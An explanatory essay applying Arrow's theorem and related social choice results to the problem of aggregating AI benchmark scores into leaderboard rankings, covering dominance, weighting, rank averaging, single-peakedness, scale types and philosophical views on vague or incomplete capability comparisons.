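GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Circles like this appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. A subject counts if it has even one circle among the 1,540 groups of three that 22 models form, so the high count doesn't mean that circles are common within a subject. Time and length also measure resource use more than capability, so these circles don't show that mathematics and programming scores would conflict in the same way.

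### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could do better than majority voting. In terms of benchmarks, he wanted a rule to meet five conditions:

- It works whatever order each benchmark puts the models in.
- It always produces a complete ordering, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- If every benchmark puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the benchmarks order those two. Arrow called this independence of irrelevant alternatives.
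- No benchmark is a dictator, meaning one whose order always prevails whenever it separates two models.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are more than two models and the rule sees only the benchmarks' orders.

The argument is short for two benchmarks. Astra scores higher than Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 but lower on Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose the rule follows ARC-AGI-3 and ranks Astra first. Now add a model Z that scores 20% on ARC-AGI-3 and 60% on the exam. Opus 5 beats Z on both benchmarks, so the rule must rank Opus 5 above Z. It must also keep Astra above Opus 5, because Z is irrelevant to that pair. Astra therefore ranks above Z, even though Z beats Astra on the exam. The rule has now followed ARC-AGI-3 in a second conflict, and repeating the step with other models shows that it must do so in every conflict, which makes ARC-AGI-3 a dictator.

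Calling every conflict a tie leads to a contradiction. Astra would tie with Opus 5, which ranks above Z, so Astra would have to rank above Z. But the benchmarks also conflict on Astra and Z, so the rule would call them tied. With more than two benchmarks, repeating a similar argument narrows the group of benchmarks that can settle a conflict to just one.

The word "dictator" can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes that a voter whose preferences always match the result may have no power over it, like a conformist on a committee of three who always copies a neighbour. Likewise, a benchmark whose order happens to match an overall ranking this month is no cause for concern, because the theorem is about what a rule would do with every possible set of results.

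The entry also includes a remark that the theorem is about trying to do too much with too little information. A leaderboard can therefore avoid the impossibility by doing less or using more information, but both options have drawbacks.

### Leaving some pairs unranked

We could do less by ranking one model above another only if it dominates. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, point out that this rule meets the other conditions if we no longer require a complete ordering. It leaves Astra and Opus 5 unranked against each other, along with every pair in the table of A, B and C. But one obscure benchmark can block a ranking on which all the others agree. Once two models have each led on some benchmark, adding more benchmarks can never make them comparable.

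If unranked pairs were published as ties, Astra would tie with both Opus 5 and Z even though Opus 5 ranks above Z, so ties would not be transitive. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that relaxing transitivity for ties alone, while keeping Arrow's other conditions, always creates a group of voters who each have a veto. Here the voters are benchmarks, and the dominance rule gives every one of them a veto.

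A leaderboard can also publish a shortlist instead of a full ranking. Gordienko and colleagues suggest the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it by a majority. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. Majority voting gave a full ranking on 40 datasets and a single winner but no full ranking on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the full set of models. For A, B and C, the shortlist would contain all three.

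*Pluralistic Leaderboards* considers a different shortlist, for users who try a leaderboard's top three models to find one they like. Suppose 60% of users prefer models A, B and C to all others, and the other 40% prefer D, E and F. A majority ranking would put A, B and C on top, leaving out all the favourites of the 40%. Listing A, B and D would include a favourite of each group, following the principle that a large group with similar preferences deserves fair representation. But D would then rank third even though most users prefer C, so third place would no longer mean third best.

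### Fixed weights and a common unit

Arrow's theorem allows a rule to use only the order on each benchmark, but the scores also show how large the gaps are. Astra leads by 32.54 points on ARC-AGI-3 and trails by 6.4 on the exam. If w is the weight of ARC-AGI-3 in a weighted average of the two, Astra ranks first when

w × 32.54 > (1 − w) × 6.4,

which means when w is above about 16%. With equal weights Astra averages about 60% and Opus 5 about 47%.

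Like the average of a capability profile, this average needs a common unit. The economist Amartya Sen showed that knowing the size of each voter's gaps between candidates is not enough to escape Arrow's impossibility theorem, because one voter's gaps must also be comparable with another's. We can check how much the unit matters here by measuring the gaps in other ways.

| How to measure a gap | Weight ARC-AGI-3 needs for Astra to lead |
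|---|---|
| Percentage points | 16% |
| Log odds of success | 16% |
| Log ratio of success rates | 13% |
| Log ratio of failure rates | 21% |

The choice of unit matters little for this pair, because Astra leads by a wide margin on the games whichever unit is used. How the benchmarks are weighted matters more. If ARC-AGI-3 were one of ten equally weighted benchmarks, and Opus 5 led by 6.4 points on each of the other nine, Opus 5 would have the higher average by about 2.5 points.

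Keeping Arrow's independence condition also requires setting the weights and units without looking at which models are on the list. That rules out dividing each benchmark's scores by their spread among current models, though this seems a neutral way to get a common unit. A new model with an extreme score on one benchmark would increase the spread there, reduce the value of a point, and perhaps reverse the order of two older models.

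Grades offer another way to add information. Suppose five benchmarks each give a model one of five grades, and we rank models by their median grade. A model graded excellent, good, good, fair and poor has a median of good, and one graded good, good, fair, fair and fair has a median of fair. Adding or removing other models changes neither median. According to the encyclopedia entry, median grading meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. It discards a lot of detail, since a model's best and worst results can change without affecting its rank. The grades must also mean the same thing on every benchmark. If each test maker sets thresholds independently, the grades may carry no more information than the models' order, in which case a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies.

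### Rankings that depend on the other models

Many leaderboards drop independence instead. They average each model's ranks across the benchmarks or report its mean win rate, which gives the same order. This method, called Borda counting, always produces an ordering.

Under this rule Astra and Opus 5 tie for first, with one first place and one second place each. Adding a weaker model can break the tie in favor of either one, depending on the new model's scores. A model that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-3 and 50% on the exam would come between them on ARC-AGI-3, moving Opus 5 down to third there, and below both on the exam. Astra's average rank would then be 1.5 and Opus 5's would be 2. If the new model instead scored 20% and 60%, it would come between them on the exam, and Opus 5 would rank first.

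Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect in real results. They took the 15 models that were most accurate on high school world history and averaged their ranks for accuracy, time and length. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude-3-Opus's rank for time by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. In the new overall ranking, GPT-3.5 was fourth and Claude-3-Opus fifth. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

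Zhang and Hardt studied this kind of instability in 2024, across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. They defined a benchmark's diversity as how much model rankings differ between its tasks, and its sensitivity as how much irrelevant changes affect the final ranking. Irrelevant changes include adding weak models and changing a metric in ways that shouldn't matter, according to the accompanying software, Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024). More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, and the rankings existing benchmarks produced were highly unstable.

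Part of this trade-off is unavoidable. If every task ranks the models in the same order, adding a weak model can't change that order, so only a benchmark whose tasks rank models differently can be unstable. But people build benchmarks with many different tasks to measure general ability. The benchmarks in the study predate the 2026 models, so its results don't show how unstable a current leaderboard is.

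Rank averaging can also be manipulated. In an election with Borda counting, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. With benchmarks, a developer can get a similar effect by choosing which models to release. If a company's flagship beats a rival on one benchmark, the company could release a cheaper model that scores between the two on that benchmark and below both on the others. The rival's average rank would get worse, while the flagship's would stay the same.

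### When disagreements follow a pattern

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle every combination of orders, but real results may be less varied. Gordienko and colleagues looked for patterns that guarantee a consistent majority. The best known is single-peakedness, which holds when the models can be arranged on a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others steadily lower on either side of it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have such preferences, majority voting never produces a circle.

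For example, on the subject of human aging, GPT-4-1106 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and GPT-4-0613 gave the shortest answers. If the models are placed on a line with GPT-4-0613 in the middle, all three measures are single-peaked, and majority rule ranks GPT-4-0613 first, GPT-3.5 second and GPT-4-1106 third. This ranking is consistent but puts the most accurate model last, so consistency alone doesn't make a ranking a measure of capability.

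The researchers tested 83 sets of models with many combinations of measures. For combinations of three measures, majority voting was consistent this often:

| Measures | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 100.00% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.84% |

The first row is weaker evidence for a single scale of capability than it seems. The accuracy measures differ only in how closely an answer must match the correct one, so they should agree. A better test would use benchmarks of clearly different abilities, such as puzzles, programming and office work.

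A philosophical argument also supports limiting the combinations of scores a rule must handle. Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that a criterion, unlike a person, cannot "change its mind" about fixed alternatives. Likewise, a given model, harness and benchmark have one expected score, so we may not need a rule that works for scores the model could never have. Hedden and Nebel reply that we often have to choose a rule before we know the facts. This is usually true of leaderboards, whose rules must also rank models nobody has built yet. Hedden and Nebel add that similar impossibility results hold even for one fixed set of facts, provided the alternatives are varied enough and the ranking depends only on their standings on the dimensions.

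### Dimensions on different kinds of scale

The benchmarks discussed so far report percentages, but other measures of AI use different scales. A time horizon is on a ratio scale, an Arena rating is on an interval scale, and the OECD's levels are ordinal. Hedden and Nebel ask how to combine such dimensions into one ordering. We could reduce time horizons to ranks, but that would lose information. We could also turn the levels into numbers, for example by counting how many models fall below each level, but those numbers would be arbitrary.

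The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that the problem is worse when dimensions fall into two or more groups, each with its own kind of scale, and the groups can't be compared with each other. Her theorem applies conditions like Arrow's to numbers instead of orders. It also requires continuity, so that a tiny change in a score cannot overturn a clear verdict, and invariance, so that changing the units or labels on a scale never changes the overall order. Any rule that meets all these conditions uses one group of dimensions and ignores the rest, even for breaking ties.

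For example, suppose model A is at level 3 for language and has a time horizon of 2 hours, while model B is at level 2 and has a horizon of 4 hours. Suppose also that levels can be as fine as we like. If a rule ranks A first, it must still do so when we relabel level 3 as 2.001, because levels are ordinal. So any lead in level, however small, outweighs a horizon that is twice as long. By continuity, A can't rank below B if both are at level 2. But if B's level were slightly higher than A's, B would have to rank first because it would lead on both measures. So by continuity, B can't rank below A at equal levels either. The two models therefore tie at equal levels, even though B's horizon is twice as long.

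Hedden and Nebel consider giving up continuity. A rule could then rank models by level and use the horizon only to break ties. They accept that strict priorities suit some concepts, but this rule would be extreme for AI capability because the slightest difference in level would outweigh any difference in horizon.

They prefer to reject invariance as Khmelnitskaya states it, because her framework contains only numbers, so a change of label can't be distinguished from a change in ability. In the example, "2.1" began as a new label for level 3 but was then treated as a real level only slightly above 2. Relabeling level 3 does not make model A any worse, and a verdict about A need not hold for a model that really is barely above level 2.

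They solve this by applying the rule to the things measured, such as "4 hours" or "can follow a conversation in several languages", instead of to bare numbers. Under such a rule, the step from what level 2 describes to what level 3 describes could be worth one doubling of the time horizon. A and B would then tie, even if someone renamed the levels or measured time in minutes.

This answers the claim that combining such dimensions is impossible, but it doesn't provide an exchange rate between them. Hedden and Nebel deliberately recommend no rule, and allow that it may be indeterminate which rule applies to a given concept. The theorem is also less of an obstacle when all the dimensions are on ratio scales with only positive values, such as hours worked and words written per minute. A weighted geometric mean then meets all the conditions, because changing a unit multiplies every model's score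 by the same factor. Khmelnitskaya's result doesn't cover this case because it allows negative values.

### Vague, incomplete or on a par

Suppose several exchange rates are equally reasonable, but some rank Astra first and others rank Opus 5 first. Philosophers disagree about what "more capable" means in such a case.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, argue that comparisons of this kind are often vague, by which they mean that more than one rule for combining the dimensions is acceptable in the context. In their example, Bill has great muscles and bones but a mediocre heart. Suzy's muscles and bones are somewhat worse than his, and we imagine a long series of versions of Suzy, each with a slightly healthier heart than the one before. The first is less healthy than Bill and the last is at least as healthy, but no single step seems to make the difference. Such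 a blurred boundary is a standard sign of vagueness.

The same series for Astra keeps its exam score at 57.2% and raises its ARC-AGI-3 score from 30% to 100%. If reasonable weights for ARC-AGI-3 range from 10% to 50%, Astra overtakes Opus 5 at an ARC-AGI-3 score of 36.6% under the highest weight and 87.8% under the lowest. Every reasonable weighting therefore puts Opus 5 first when Astra scores below 36.6%, and Astra first when it scores above 87.8%. Astra's real score of 62.7% is in between, so the comparison is a borderline case.

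On this view, it can still be true that one of the two models is at least as capable as the other, since every acceptable weighting puts them in some order, but it is indeterminate which order is right. Those who think such comparisons are incomplete hold instead that neither model is at least as capable as the other, so anyone who picks weights creates an order that did not exist before.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argued in 2002 that two things can also be on a par. Suppose neither Astra nor Opus 5 is more capable. If they were exactly equal, one more point on ARC-AGI-3 would make Astra more capable. Such a small improvement does not seem enough to do that, so the models are not equal either. Chang argues that they are still comparable. A much worse version of Opus 5 would clearly be comparable with Astra, because Astra would be better. That version could be improved in small steps, each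 on one dimension, until it matched the real Opus 5. No such step should turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. So the two models are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal, a relation Chang calls parity.

Someone who thinks the comparison is vague can answer both parts of the argument. We may hesitate after the small improvement because it was already unclear whether Astra was better. The gradual series has the same form as the series of Suzys, where a principle about small steps leads from a true statement to a false one. The series is therefore weak support for parity, though this doesn't show that parity is false.

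D'Ambrosio and Hedden favour the view that comparisons are complete but vague, though their framework treats completeness and vagueness as separate questions. Vagueness depends on how many rules are acceptable, and completeness depends on whether each rule orders every pair. Their series of Suzys supports the claim that comparisons are vague, but doesn't show that they are complete. More benchmark results can't settle which of the three views is right, because all three are consistent with the same scores.

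The views lead to different advice about leaderboards. If the comparison is vague, a published ranking is one legitimate way to make "more capable" precise, and its publisher should say that there are others. If the comparison is incomplete, the ranking puts the models in an order they don't have. If the models are on a par, a buyer has to choose between different strengths, and tossing a coin may be a poor way to do it.

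### When ranking is easy

All these views agree that a dominant model is more capable. How often one model dominates depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose two models are equally likely to lead on each of d independent benchmarks, with no ties. A particular model leads on all of them with probability (1/2)^d, and either model could be the one that does, so the chance that one dominates is

2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1−d).

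Benchmarks usually correlate, which makes it more likely that one of two models leads on all d benchmarks. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.5, the chance is 2/(d + 1). To see why, we can write the first model's lead on each benchmark as a separate random number minus one shared random number, with all d + 1 numbers drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Any two of these leads then correlate at 0.5. The first model leads on every benchmark exactly when the shared number is the smallest, which has a chance of 1/(d + 1). The second model has the same chance, so the total is 2/(d + 1).

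| Number of benchmarks | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 59 | practically 0 | 3% |

The last row uses the number of benchmarks in the Epoch index. With that many benchmarks, one of two similar models almost never beats the other on every one, even when the benchmarks are substantially correlated.

The figures assume the models are equally likely to lead, so they understate how often an old or small model loses to a frontier one. A model with a 99% chance of leading on each of five independent benchmarks leads on all five 95% of the time. With 59 benchmarks, that falls to 55%, because there are more chances for an odd result. Dominance is therefore too strict a test for very unequal systems, and a better one is whether any reasonable weighting reverses the order. If a system leads by 40 points on nine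 abilities and trails by 5 on a tenth, the tenth needs about 89% of the weight before that system falls behind overall.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on large gaps of this kind in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They respond to the objection that the idea of superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people, treats intelligence as a fluid that we can keep pumping out of the ground. They agree that intelligence is not a single quantity and that more of it may not always bring more power. But they argue that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is still clear, even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either.

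People can be ranked above chimpanzees even though they may not do better on every task. In a Japanese experiment published in 2007, a young chimpanzee recalled the positions of briefly shown numerals better than university students did, though he had practiced much more. Few people would give that skill enough weight to rank chimpanzees above humans. A gap in ability can therefore be obvious even when there is no scale to measure it and neither side leads on every task.

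This is a good answer to the objection, since a system could be far ahead of people on almost everything that matters even if no single number measures intelligence. It doesn't help rank Astra and Opus 5, which are close enough that their order depends on which reasonable weights are chosen. It also doesn't show that AI will get that far ahead of people. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on other arguments for that, including that biological brains have limitations that machines don't share.
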